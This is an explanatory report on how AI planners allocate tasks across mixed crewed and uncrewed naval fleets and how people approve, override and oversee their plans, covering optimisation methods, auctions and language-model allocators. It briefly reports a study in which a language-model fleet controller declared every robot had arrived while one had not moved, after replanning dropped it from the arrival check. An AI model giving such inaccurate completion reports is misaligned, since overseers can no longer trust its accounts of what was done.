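# Human override and oversight in AI planning for mixed crewed and uncrewed fleets

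## What is a mixed fleet, and what does its AI planner decide?

A mixed fleet is a group of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, such as ships or aircraft, that carry out one shared plan. The uncrewed vehicles have nobody on board and are steered by software or by people elsewhere. The US Navy uses the term "hybrid fleet", and "manned-unmanned teaming" when the two kinds of vehicle work closely together. Researchers use the broader term "human-machine teaming". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective by interacting and communicating.

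A ship's staff can assign work to three or four vehicles with a chart and a radio. For dozens, navies want help from a planner, which is software that proposes which asset does which task, and when. An asset is anything the planner can assign, such as a ship, an aircraft, a boat, a sensor or a stock of fuel. A task is a piece of work with a place and a time, such as searching an area or escorting a merchant ship through a strait. A plan matches assets to tasks. Military staffs use the term "course of action" for a complete candidate plan that the planner presents to a commander.

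A made-up rescue shows how the remaining terms fit together. A fishing boat has sunk and its crew is adrift. A frigate can send a helicopter and an uncrewed boat to search two areas. Based on the current, the staff estimate a 0.6 chance that the survivors are in the northern area and a 0.4 chance that they are in the southern area. If the survivors are in the area being searched, the helicopter has a 0.9 chance of finding them and the uncrewed boat has a 0.5 chance. Sending the helicopter north and the uncrewed boat south gives a chance of success of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Swapping them gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The planner uses this formula, called the objective function, to score each plan, and the first plan scores higher.

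A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet, however high its score. Suppose the helicopter must land with a reserve of fuel, and the northern area is too far away for it to do so. The planner must then discard the 0.74 plan and offer the 0.66 one.

Leaving fuel aside, suppose the officer on watch has just heard a trawler's skipper report a flare in the south, and sends the helicopter there. This is an override, a human act that blocks, changes or replaces an automated plan or action. It lowers the planner's score from 0.74 to 0.66, but those scores don't take the flare into account. If the staff enter the sighting and revise the odds to 0.2 for the north and 0.8 for the south, the planner computes the plan again (this is replanning) and selects the south, which now scores 0.82 against 0.58 for the north. The officer could still have been wrong, since the flare might have come from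 some other vessel. Override is one part of oversight, which includes everything people do to direct, watch, check and correct the planner.

### Three layers of decision

People often talk about "the AI" in a mixed fleet as if there were one. It helps to separate three layers.

The lowest level of control is the autonomy that steers a single vehicle. It keeps an uncrewed boat on its heading and clear of other traffic, or holds an aircraft at its height and speed. The planner is the next level up. It allocates work across the whole fleet but does not steer any vehicle. *Navy successfully demonstrates swarm mission planning tech* (Naval Air Systems Command, 2025) describes a working example, the US Navy's Optimized Cross Domain Swarm Sensing program. Its software runs thousands of simulations to find the best combination and arrangement of drones and sensors for a given goal at sea. A person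 at the top level has authority over both the planner and the vehicles.

The layers fail in different ways. If a boat steers perfectly to the wrong search area, the fault is in the planning, and a better autopilot won't fix it. A person can also step in at either layer, by taking over the steering of one boat or by changing what the whole fleet is doing.

Not every mixed operation has all three layers. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot of a crewed fighter gave high-level directives to an uncrewed jet built by the company Anduril. The pilot did the allocating and directed the bottom layer more or less directly. This is workable with one companion aircraft but gets harder as the number grows. NAVAIR (2025) announced a Navy test with the software company Shield AI in which up to two uncrewed aircraft would fly at once, partly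 to see how operators direct several autonomous systems in real time.

Chen and colleagues define autonomy as a higher level of automation, marked by self-determination and by operation without human intervention. Taken literally, this definition would exclude any vehicle that a person can overrule. Navies use the word more loosely, for vehicles that need no continuous steering but still work within limits that people set.

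How much the person in charge has to do depends on the arrangement. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. In the rescue above, the planner would recommend sending the helicopter north, and the helicopter would stay on deck until the officer agreed. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes. For example, if fog closes in while an uncrewed aircraft is watching a shipping lane, the planner might move the aircraft's patrol line ten miles east. The officer would get a notice and could cancel the move.

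If the officer doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy or asleep, the work stops when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on the loop. One mission can use both arrangements, for instance by requiring approval before anything launches and then allowing small route changes without it.

### How a plan reaches an aircraft

On 10 September 2026, the US Navy tested the connection between these layers during the Gray Flag 2026 exercise at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The test used a system called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP). According to *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), human planners first used the Navy's existing planning software to set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities (what it may do) and limitations. CAMP then translated that plan into a format that an autonomous aircraft can use. An MQ-20 Avenger,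 standing in for future models, carried out its assigned portion, and the team reviewed the results.

In this account, people chose who does what, and CAMP only translated the plans. That matters a good deal in a fleet with many makes of vehicle, because planners would otherwise have to rewrite every plan in each manufacturer's format. Captain Todd Keith, who manages the programme, made roughly this case to Ceder (2026) in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, saying that connecting the way operators plan today with the way autonomous aircraft will fly can "reduce the burden on our operators".

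The aircraft's maker, General Atomics, gave a bolder account in a press release carried by Seapower, *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026). It says the data sent to the aircraft included the mission's objectives and constraints, which the company's software used to adapt the plan in real time as the scenario changed. The company also credits the software with understanding a commander's intent and exercising "autonomous judgment".

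A manufacturer has an incentive to describe its product this way, and some of the participants in the exercise were simulated, so the claim deserves some caution. But the difference between the two accounts matters for oversight. Approval before take-off covers the plan actually flown only if the aircraft executes that plan unchanged. If software on the aircraft's side rewrites it on the way, somebody has to decide which changes need a person's consent. The Navy seems to have had this in mind from the start. Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026), which reported the Navy's selection of General Atomics in the spring, listed among the planned features configurable rules of engagement (the orders that govern the use of force) and configurable "AI decision thresholds", which are presumably settings for when the software may decide by itself.

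### Mixed fleets in late 2026

The fleet size cited most often is 500 ships, 350 crewed and 150 uncrewed. Galdorisi's *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships* recounts that Admiral Michael Gilday announced this goal when he was head of the US Navy, and that the Navy later wrote it into its *Force Design 2045* and its Navigation Plan. The goal is attractive partly because crews are expensive. Galdorisi estimates that personnel account for seventy percent of the lifetime cost of owning a surface ship. The Navy has also been shrinking since 1987, when it had 594 ships.

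In May 2026 the Navy published a newer, nearer-term shipbuilding plan, in which it expects to have 450 vessels by 2031, made up of 299 warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 uncrewed vessels, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). About 18 percent of the fleet would then be uncrewed, compared with 30 percent in the 500-ship goal. The Navy wants to buy 47 medium uncrewed surface vessels and 16 uncrewed underwater vessels in that period. It has a separate target of 355 crewed ships by fiscal year 2040, according to Seapower's *FY 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment but Questions Remain*.

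These are intentions, and earlier long-range plans also promised growth that did not come. The Washington Times (2026) counted 291 battle force ships in May, 64 short of what US law already requires. Congress has been especially slow to fund the uncrewed part of the fleet. Galdorisi, who favours the hybrid fleet, concedes that Congress "has a point" because the Navy has asked for billions of dollars without giving a basic account of how it will use the vessels. In September 2026 the Navy set up a centre in Virginia to help integrate uncrewed platforms (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*).

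In the most visible step at sea, the strike group of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt deployed on 8 October with an uncrewed surface vessel. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, said it was the first carrier group to deploy with one of that size, but he called the vessel both "medium-sized" and "large-size". *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not name the model when asked. The Navy has not disclosed what the vessel carries either, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. By 23 November the carrier had reached the Middle East and relieved another there, as *USS Theodore Roosevelt replaces USS George Washington in the Middle East* (Ceder, 2026) reports. Nobody outside the Navy can tell from the public information how closely the uncrewed vessel works with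 the crewed ships, or whether any planner assigns its tasks.

The Navy has already used smaller uncrewed craft in its operations. Vincent writes that in the summer of 2026 it used a Corsair, an uncrewed boat made by Saronic, to rescue the two crew members of a downed helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz, and that it cleared mines there with uncrewed underwater vehicles.

Other countries are moving the same way. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed a hybrid Royal Navy, in which crewed ships, submarines and aircraft would operate alongside uncrewed ones.

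Operating crewed and uncrewed vessels together creates difficulties that fleet targets don't show. After UNITAS 25, a large multinational naval exercise, Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello said that integrating so many robotic systems had been the hardest part of organizing it. One reason, Fabey reports in *UNITAS 25 provides lessons for integrating unmanned systems in hybrid fleet*, is that the craft are hard to detect, so conventional vessels nearby may come into conflict with them. Sardiello's staff could tell a robot where to be and when, but they also had to keep the crewed ships around it safe, which adds a constraint for a planner.

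### The case against mixing them

In an August 2026 analysis, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, advised the Navy to develop ways of operating that rely on uncrewed systems alone, instead of teaming them with crewed forces. The analysis is based on wargames that Hudson ran with the Navy over three years, according to the defence publisher Janes.

*Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) cites Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at Hudson, who argues that teaming crewed and uncrewed units wastes the particular advantages of each. The clearest case is stealth. A submarine or a stealthy fighter stays hidden only if its uncrewed companion is equally hard to detect. A companion that stealthy, with enough range to set out from a distance without drawing attention, will be expensive and complex, so the Navy could afford few of them and would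 hesitate to lose any. That defeats the purpose of leaving the crew out, which was to make the craft cheap and expendable. Clark adds that a decade of naval experiments mostly tested how uncrewed systems could complement crewed units, for example as remote sensors or decoys. If that is right, the Navy has much less evidence about what uncrewed systems could do alone.

The argument is good, but it applies only to tasks in which a crewed vehicle has to hide. A boat that picks up aircrew from the water, or one that widens the radar coverage around a convoy, has no stealthy partner whose position it could reveal. Clark grants that a medium uncrewed vessel could usefully carry extra missiles for a carrier group. Hudson had not yet released the report on the wargames when Clark briefed reporters in July, so outsiders could not yet check how the games had produced the conclusions.

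The Navy's own statements favour integration, contrary to the analysis, though the main ones predate it and so don't answer it. The May shipbuilding plan calls for uncrewed systems to be "fully integrated with current force structure". After a teaming test in December 2025, Rear Admiral Tony Rossi, who runs the Navy's uncrewed aviation programmes, said in a NAVAIR statement (2026) that integrating AI-enabled autonomy across crewed and uncrewed aircraft "will be critical" to future carrier air wings. Galdorisi argued in February that crewed and uncrewed vessels must fight as one force and not merely sail together. None of them addresses the problem of stealth. The October deployment shows that the Navy has not changed its approach, but it doesn't settle the argument.

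Even if Clark is right, a force made up only of uncrewed vessels would still need a planner, because it would still have more tasks than its vessels could cover. Someone must also still be able to overrule the plan, probably from much further away.

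## How does a planner allocate tasks and scarce assets?

With one helicopter, one uncrewed boat and two areas to search, a planner has only two plans to compare. Real fleets have more of everything, so planners need a general way to write the problem down. Mathematicians call the simplest version the assignment problem. Let v(i,j) stand for the value of having asset i do task j. Let x(i,j) equal 1 if the plan gives task j to asset i, and 0 if it doesn't. The planner has to choose the x's so as to

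maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ v(i,j) x(i,j)

subject to Σⱼ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every asset i, and Σᵢ x(i,j) ≤ 1 for every task j.

The top line, the objective function, adds up the values of all the pairings in the plan. The constraints allow each asset at most one task and each task at most one asset. In the rescue of the fishing crew, the value of each pairing was the chance of finding the survivors with that vehicle in that area. People or other software generally supply the values, and a planner takes them as given.

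Suppose a navy has a crewed frigate and two uncrewed boats, A and B. It has to escort a merchant ship, search for a missing yacht and keep watch on a strait. The staff score every pairing on one scale:

| | Escort | Search | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate (crewed) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Boat A (uncrewed) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Boat B (uncrewed) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

There are six ways to give each vessel one task:

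| Escort | Search | Watch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | Frigate | Boat B | 7 + 8 + 5 = 20 |
| Frigate | Boat B | Boat A | 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 |
| Boat A | Boat B | Frigate | 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 |
| Frigate | Boat A | Boat B | 9 + 3 + 5 = 17 |
| Boat B | Frigate | Boat A | 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 |
| Boat B | Boat A | Frigate | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |

The best plan sends the frigate to search, although it is better at escorting. Most people assigning tasks by hand would start with the largest number in the table, the frigate's 9 for the escort. They would then take the largest value still available, B's 6 for the search, which leaves A with the watch and gives a total of 19. This approach, which programmers call a greedy method, scores one point less than the best plan. Compared with that plan, the frigate and B each gain 1, but A drops from 7 to 4.

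So the best plan can look like a mistake to an officer who checks one ship at a time. Moving the frigate back to the escort task would lower the plan's score by at least one point.

### What a scarce asset is worth

The same table gives a measure of scarcity. Without the frigate, the best plan has A escorting and B searching, for 13 points, so the frigate is worth 7. Losing either boat leaves a best total of 15, so each boat is worth 5.

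These figures differ from what the vessels score in the plan. Boat A contributes 7 of the 20 points, but losing it lowers the total by only 5, because the frigate can take over the escort while B moves to the search. The figures also can't be added together to find the effect of losing several vessels. Losing both boats leaves the frigate alone with 9 points, a fall of 11 rather than the 10 that adding their separate figures would give, because each boat partly covers for the other. Staff have to run the planner again to find the effect of each combination of losses.

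An asset's scarcity value is also what the plan loses by holding it in reserve. Holding one boat back today loses 5 points. Suppose there is an even chance of a distress call, a free boat answering it would be worth 12 points, and no busy vessel could break off in time. The reserve is then worth 6 points on average, so the boat should wait. If the chance is one in three, the reserve is worth 4 points and the boat should work.

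A planner that scores only the tasks on its list will never make this calculation. An idle boat scores nothing, so the planner will assign it to any task with a positive value. The staff have to put the reserve into the model, either as a constraint (one boat stays free) or as a value for staying free, or else withhold the reserve from the planner. *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) describes a concept for a German Army helicopter pilot who commands a team of drones. Before planning starts, the pilot chooses whether to withhold some of the drones from the automation for use elsewhere.

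### What real fleets add

The basic formula leaves out most of what makes naval planning hard, including time. A merchant ship may enter the strait at six in the morning whether or not an escort is there, so the model needs a start time for each task and a constraint that keeps that time within a set window. Once tasks have times, one asset usually does several in a row, and the value of each task depends on where the asset has just been.

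Fuel is another limit. The planning system built by Cummings, How and colleagues in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* treats refueling at base as a task with a deadline it must meet regardless of score. A vehicle may refuel early if this lets it finish more tasks on time. The software manages refueling without the operator, to limit their workload.

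Some tasks need two vehicles. If a tow needs both boats, sending only one achieves nothing. The modeller adds a variable y, which is 1 if the tow happens and 0 if it doesn't, requires x(A,tow) + x(B,tow) = 2y, and attaches the value of the tow to y. Open-ended tasks also need a limit, because a wide search can occupy drones for hours. Mendes Pedro and Schulte's planner uses the size of the area and a maximum time to calculate how many drones to send.

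A planner usually has several aims at once. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in drone fleets, gives a general objective that adds weighted terms for mission time, energy, delay, safety risk, communication cost and loss of privacy, then subtracts a weighted term for service quality. The weights determine how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given amount of risk, so choosing them is a command decision even if an engineer enters them.

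In the basic allocation problem, where each asset gets one task, a planner can find the best plan without listing every possibility. The Hungarian method, published in 1955, does this with an amount of work that grows roughly with the cube of the fleet's size. Doubling the fleet makes the work about eight times larger, and an ordinary laptop can handle hundreds of vehicles. Listing every plan would take far longer. Ten assets and ten tasks can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty of each in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer 77 years to list at a billion per second.

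Adding time windows, routes, shared fuel and joint tasks breaks the structure that the Hungarian method relies on and makes the problem NP-hard. This means that no known method solves every large case in a time that grows only modestly with its size. Some large cases are still easy to solve while some small ones are hard, and it is difficult to tell which beforehand.

Planners therefore have to make trade-offs. *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution* (2025) compares the options for crowded spaces. Hungarian and greedy assignment can handle very large teams but ignore the possibility that robots will block each other's way. Methods that choose tasks and paths together account for this, but they need too much computing for teams of hundreds.

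### Integer programming

Integer programming is the standard method when one computer gathers all the information. The modeller writes the objective and constraints as sums of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. In a mixed-integer program, others, such as start times, may take any value. A general-purpose solver then searches for the best answer, usually by a procedure called branch and bound.

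For example, suppose the tanker supplying the three vessels carries three extra loads of fuel, and the frigate's search and boat A's escort each need two. The 20-point plan needs four loads, so the planner can't use it.

The solver first drops the whole-number rule, so each x can be anywhere between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, but its answer makes no sense as a plan because it assigns three quarters of the frigate to the search and one quarter to the escort, and splits the boats in the same way. The answer scores 19.75, and no real plan can score more, because every real plan also satisfies the relaxed rules.

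Next the solver branches on one of the fractions, say the frigate's share of the search. It solves the relaxed problem twice more, once with the frigate forbidden to search and once with the frigate required to. With the frigate forbidden, the answer is a plan with no fractions, in which the frigate escorts, A watches, and B searches, for a total of 19. With the frigate required to search, even the relaxed total is only 18. No plan in that branch can beat 19, so the solver discards the branch without evaluating its plans individually. This proves that 19 is the best possible score. On a large problem the solver may repeat these steps millions of times, and the running time depends mostly on how many branches it can discard early.

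If the solver runs to the end, it guarantees either the best plan the model allows or a proof that no plan meets all the constraints. If someone stops it early, it returns the best plan found so far and a limit on how much better any other plan could be. For example, after the relaxed solution above, a staff that had the 19-point plan would know it was at most 0.75 points short of the best. The guarantee applies only to the model, so if the model values boat A's escort at 7 when it is really worth 5, the solver will find the best plan for the wrong value.

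FLEET, a planner for robot teams by Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a fuller optimization program. Its variables represent which robot does each task, when each task starts, and which of two tasks comes first if one robot does both. Its constraints assign every task to exactly one robot with the right capabilities, delay each task until the tasks it depends on are finished, and prevent a robot from doing two tasks at once. The objective is mainly to finish the last task as early as possible, with smaller weights for sharing the work evenly and matching robots to tasks that suit them.

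The rule against doing two things at once takes some ingenuity, because it applies only if one robot has both tasks. FLEET writes it with a very large number, M. If robot i does tasks j and k, and j comes first, then j must finish before k starts:

start(j) + duration(j) ≤ start(k) + M(1 − y) + M(2 − x(i,j) − x(i,k))

Here y is 1 if j comes before k. When both x's and y equal 1, the M terms vanish and the rule applies. Otherwise at least one M remains, which makes the right-hand side so large that the rule holds automatically. A second inequality covers the opposite order. This method needs one yes-or-no variable for each pair of tasks on each robot. Ten robots and forty tasks need 7,800 of them, which explains much of the slowness.

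Rivera and colleagues give the solver 120 seconds and let it stop sooner if it comes within 1 percent of the best possible score. If time runs out, FLEET uses the best plan found so far, and if there is none, it switches to an auction. This seems sensible for work at sea, where it is usually more useful to have a nearly perfect plan in two minutes than to wait an hour for a perfect one.

Designers also need to decide what a planner does when no plan is possible. *RobotFleet* (2025) presents an open-source planner that assigns tasks in rotation if its integer program has no solution. That keeps robots busy in a laboratory, but a naval staff would need to know that its demands conflict, so that somebody could decide which one to relax.

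### Auctions and the bundle algorithm

An auction spreads the planning across the fleet. Each vehicle's computer calculates the value of taking on a task and broadcasts it as a bid. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the best-known version for teams of vehicles, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. A bundle is the list of tasks a vehicle has provisionally taken on. The algorithm alternates between two phases.

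In the bundle-building phase, each vehicle's bid for a task is the amount its own score would rise if it added that task at the best point on its route. The vehicle ignores tasks for which it has already received a higher bid, adds the remaining task with the highest bid to its bundle, and repeats until the bundle is full or no task is worth adding.

In the consensus phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their records of the highest bid on each task and which vehicle made it, and the highest bid wins. A vehicle that loses a task removes it and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost task. All the vehicles then build bundles again, and the process repeats until the records stop changing.

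With one task per vessel and no fuel limit, the frigate first bids 9 for the escort, boat A bids 7 for the escort and boat B bids 6 for the search. After the vessels exchange bids, A loses the escort to the frigate. A's bid of 3 for the search would lose to B's 6, so A bids 4 for the watch, which no other vessel has bid for. The bidding ends with a plan worth 19 points, one fewer than the best plan.

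Under the conditions that Choi and colleagues assume, the vehicles' bidding produces the same assignment that a central greedy method would have chosen, even though no vehicle has complete information. Cummings and colleagues point out that a vehicle needs to know only what the others bid, not where they are or where they are going.

The algorithm guarantees that the vehicles will agree on a plan in which no two of them claim the same task, and that the plan's total value will be at least half that of the best possible plan. The MIT thesis behind the algorithm, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, states the same 50 percent bound.

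When each vehicle takes one task, the greedy plan is worth at least half as much as the best plan. This is because each greedy choice rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, one involving the same vehicle and one involving the same task. Neither can be worth more than the choice itself, or the greedy method would have taken it first. The greedy plan can come close to this limit. For example, if a frigate scores 10 for an escort and 9 for a search, and a boat scores 9 for the escort and 0 for the search, the greedy plan scores 10 and the best plan scores 18. In most cases the greedy plan loses much less, as with the 19 out of 20 above.

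Both guarantees depend on diminishing returns, meaning that the tasks already in a vehicle's bundle never make another task more valuable to it. This condition easily fails at sea. Two wrecks in a distant bay may each be hardly worth the fuel, but a boat that is going to inspect one can inspect the other with little extra fuel. Its bid for the second wreck then rises after it takes the first, and the vehicles may keep outbidding each other without settling. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) addresses this problem for satellites that calculate their scores by integer programming. Those scores break the condition, so each satellite adjusts its bids in a way that preserves agreement. The adjusted bids no longer equal the true gain, which presumably makes the plan somewhat worse.

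The other condition is a network that connects all the vehicles. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested how lost messages affect an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, in which vehicles don't have to wait for each other. Before setting off, four simulated robots had to divide ten places to visit among themselves. With perfect communication, the robots reached a complete plan in all 100 trials and kept it stable in 98. When the simulator dropped half the messages, they reached a complete plan in 35 trials and a stable one in 9.

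Two of the rival methods produced a complete and stable plan every time. In one, each robot solves the same assignment problem from the same starting information, so there are no bids to lose. This is an advantage, but the test overstates it because every robot knew every location from the start. Poor communication also harmed the bundle algorithm less in full missions, where the robots kept reallocating tasks as they moved. The longest route under the bundle algorithm averaged 26.9 steps across 24 kinds of poor communication, about 10 percent more than the 24.5 steps of the best method.

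The 50 percent bound applies to a plan's total value, not to other aims such as finishing early. In Lott and Honary's planning test with perfect communication, the bundle algorithm's longest route had a median of 40 steps, compared with 21 for the best method, a genetic algorithm that breeds and mutates whole team plans. The genetic algorithm used about fifteen times as much computing. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the usual scoring doesn't suit keeping total travel short either. Engineers have still kept extending the bundle algorithm. One variant adds time windows and load limits, and another cuts communication by 52 percent by broadcasting only when something changes.

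### Central or distributed?

A central planner can weigh all the tasks and assets together, which matters most when tasks depend on each other. A tow that needs two boats is easy to write into an integer program but awkward to auction, because neither boat can sensibly value half a tow. The weakness of central planning, as Lott and Honary note, is that communication, computing and authority are all in one place. If that place fails, or the problem gets too big for it, the fleet has no plan.

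Distributed planning reacts faster and has no single point of failure, though vehicles with different information may duplicate each other's work. In Cummings and colleagues' system, four vehicles could divide ten tasks in under a second and continue their plans if they lost the link to the ground station. But distributed planning can be slow on larger problems. In Lott and Honary's planning test, increasing the number of places from ten to fifty raised the bundle algorithm's median computing time from 0.09 seconds to 310 seconds, including the time spent checking that the plan was stable.

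Mendes Pedro and Schulte suggest choosing between central and distributed planning by task. They propose distributed planning for reconnaissance because finding good search paths for many drones together takes too much computation for one central optimiser. They warn that when each drone plans for itself, the separate plans may be so hard to compare that nobody can define success for the whole team. A commander would then have no single plan to approve or reject. They had not yet tested the concept in the planned trials with army pilots, so this remains a design argument.

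Cummings and colleagues combined the two approaches. The operator and a central mission manager decide which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles divide those tasks among themselves with the bundle algorithm. This keeps a person in charge of the fleet's goals without requiring them to decide every small swap.

### How a crewed ship differs in the model

The assignment formula represents the crewed frigate and the uncrewed boats in the same way, as rows of numbers. Modellers have to add the differences between them, the most important of which is risk to the crew.

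The staff can account for risk to a crew with a penalty or a prohibition. Suppose a storm is moving towards the search area, and the staff subtract r points from the frigate's search to reflect the danger to its crew. The plan that scored 20 now scores 20 − r. Once r exceeds 1, the 19-point plan wins, so the frigate escorts the merchant ship and uncrewed boat B goes into the storm. A small change in r can therefore move the crew into or out of danger, and a valuable enough task will always outweigh the penalty. A prohibition sets x(frigate, search) to 0, which keeps the frigate out of the search whatever the score. The objective given by Han and colleagues has a general term for safety risk but none specific to crews, since their subject is drones, so a mixed fleet would need to add one.

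Crews also get tired, so a crewed ship needs limits on working hours, while an uncrewed boat needs only limits on fuel and maintenance. The planner also has to tell a crew what to do. *An Integrated Dynamic Method for Allocating Roles and Planning Tasks* (Fusaro, Lamon and colleagues, 2021) describes an integer program for factories where people and robots share a job. The program treats people and robots alike when it allocates tasks, but a robot then starts its task, while a person gets a message. For a ship, a sensible planner would wait for the captain's acknowledgement and replan if the captain declined.

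The factory program also adds a penalty for assigning a busy worker, which shrinks as the worker's current task nears its end. The planner can therefore wait for a well-suited worker who is nearly free instead of assigning a poorly suited one who is free now. This feature would carry over well to a fleet, where a frigate that has almost finished a search might be worth waiting for.

Crewed platforms often control the uncrewed ones as well. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, include this control in their definition of crewed-uncrewed teaming and say that a central planner is usually located in the crewed command vehicle. If boats A and B can work only under the frigate's control, losing the frigate forfeits all 20 points instead of 7. If the escort task takes boat A out of radio range of the frigate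 while the frigate is searching, the 20-point plan is not possible.

In an auction, a person or a program has to bid for the crewed ship. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended the bundle algorithm so that one member of a team can bid on behalf of another. Their version works at any level of control, from vehicles that decide everything among themselves to full human control. An officer could presumably use it to bid for a ship that has no bidding software, though they tested it only on simulated robots.

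### Language models and learned allocators

A solver needs its tasks, values and constraints in exact form, but commanders give instructions in ordinary language. Much of the recent work uses language models to translate those instructions for the solver. Han and colleagues describe the language model as an interface that turns instructions into tasks and constraints, and say that it "does not replace the optimization model". Some researchers, however, have let language models choose the assignments.

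In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) used language models to write plans for a fleet of twenty simulated robots. In three of 13 selected runs, the saved plan sent an extra robot to collect cargo that already had a carrier. These plans were valid in form but broke the rule that each task goes to at most one asset. An integer program with that rule as a constraint cannot produce such a plan, but Tuzov and colleagues needed a separate check to remove the extra robot.

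They also gave language models 44 test commands without moving any robots. Across five set-ups on a desktop computer, 70.0 to 87.3 percent of the plans passed the automatic checks. Those figures probably overstate how many plans were correct, since the checks covered only part of each command. One test counted the destinations in the plan but didn't compare them with the ones in the order. In another simulation, the system reported that all the robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. Replanning had dropped that robot from the list used to check arrivals, so the report matched the new plan but not the original order.

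Researchers have also trained allocators by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation. *Towards Efficient Low Altitude Sensing* (2026) represents tasks and drones as two networks, trains a program to match them, and reports better results than the benchmark methods. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) compares a language-model allocator with two trained by reinforcement learning. The language-model allocator succeeded on 76 percent of tasks without any training, against 73 and 77 percent for the other two. Prompting the language model without checking its output had produced inconsistent plans and failures in execution.

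The more promising designs divide the work. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated a city with a spreading fire and people moving through the streets. A language model wrote the subtasks, such as escorting a group to safety, and decided how many drones should keep searching. A linear program, which is closely related to an integer program, then assigned the subtasks to ground robots to minimise total time. The system rescued 98 percent of the people, compared with 89 percent for the strongest competitor. Each run had about 35 people, so the gap is roughly three people, and there were only five runs. Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt the competing methods in their own simulator instead of running the original software.

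One of those competitors rescued only 32.5 percent. Its language model repeatedly treated the search as complete because the robots had looked at every area once, although people were still moving. No solver could have fixed this, because a linear program assigns only the tasks it receives, and the language model had not included further searching.

FLEET shows most clearly what the language model and the solver each contribute. Its language model breaks an instruction into tasks and rates how well each robot suits each one, and an integer program solver uses those ratings to find the best plan. On simulated household jobs for two agents, the full system succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent with the solver but without the model's ratings, and 28 percent with neither. The ratings made the biggest difference where the agents had different abilities, as they do in a mixed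 fleet, raising success from 27 to 67 percent. Because the solver uses these ratings, its proof that a plan is best depends on a language model's estimates.

The solver looks less essential in these results. SMART-LLM, which uses a language model to divide up the work, scored 57 percent, almost the same as FLEET, and did slightly better on jobs where the order of the steps mattered. Rivera and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, partly with GPT-4o, and models have improved a great deal since, so a newer one might well match or beat the hybrid's success rate. It still couldn't guarantee that its plan is within a given distance of the best one, or that the plan obeys every constraint unless separate software checks it.

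## Do AI planners make better plans than people?

A solver can prove that a plan is the best one its model allows, but good staff might still make a better one because they know things the model leaves out. The US Air Force has directly compared planning software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams get two weeks to build planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, solve simulated problems with and without the tools.

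Each of the early experiments covered one small part of the job. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025). The first DASH experiment dealt with how to respond to something that appeared in the scenario, the second with which asset should respond, and the third with the complete course of action. The simulated forces included ships and satellites because the Air Force wanted battle managers to look beyond its own aircraft. The experiments were not specifically about mixed fleets, but the planner of a mixed fleet also has to decide which asset does which task.

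### DASH-1: seven times faster

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first experiment, which took place in April 2025. Four companies and a team of Air Force coders built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. For each thing that appeared in the scenario, the tools had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it.

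The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then through a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had managed alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team that ran the experiment, said that the software's errors were "on par with human error".

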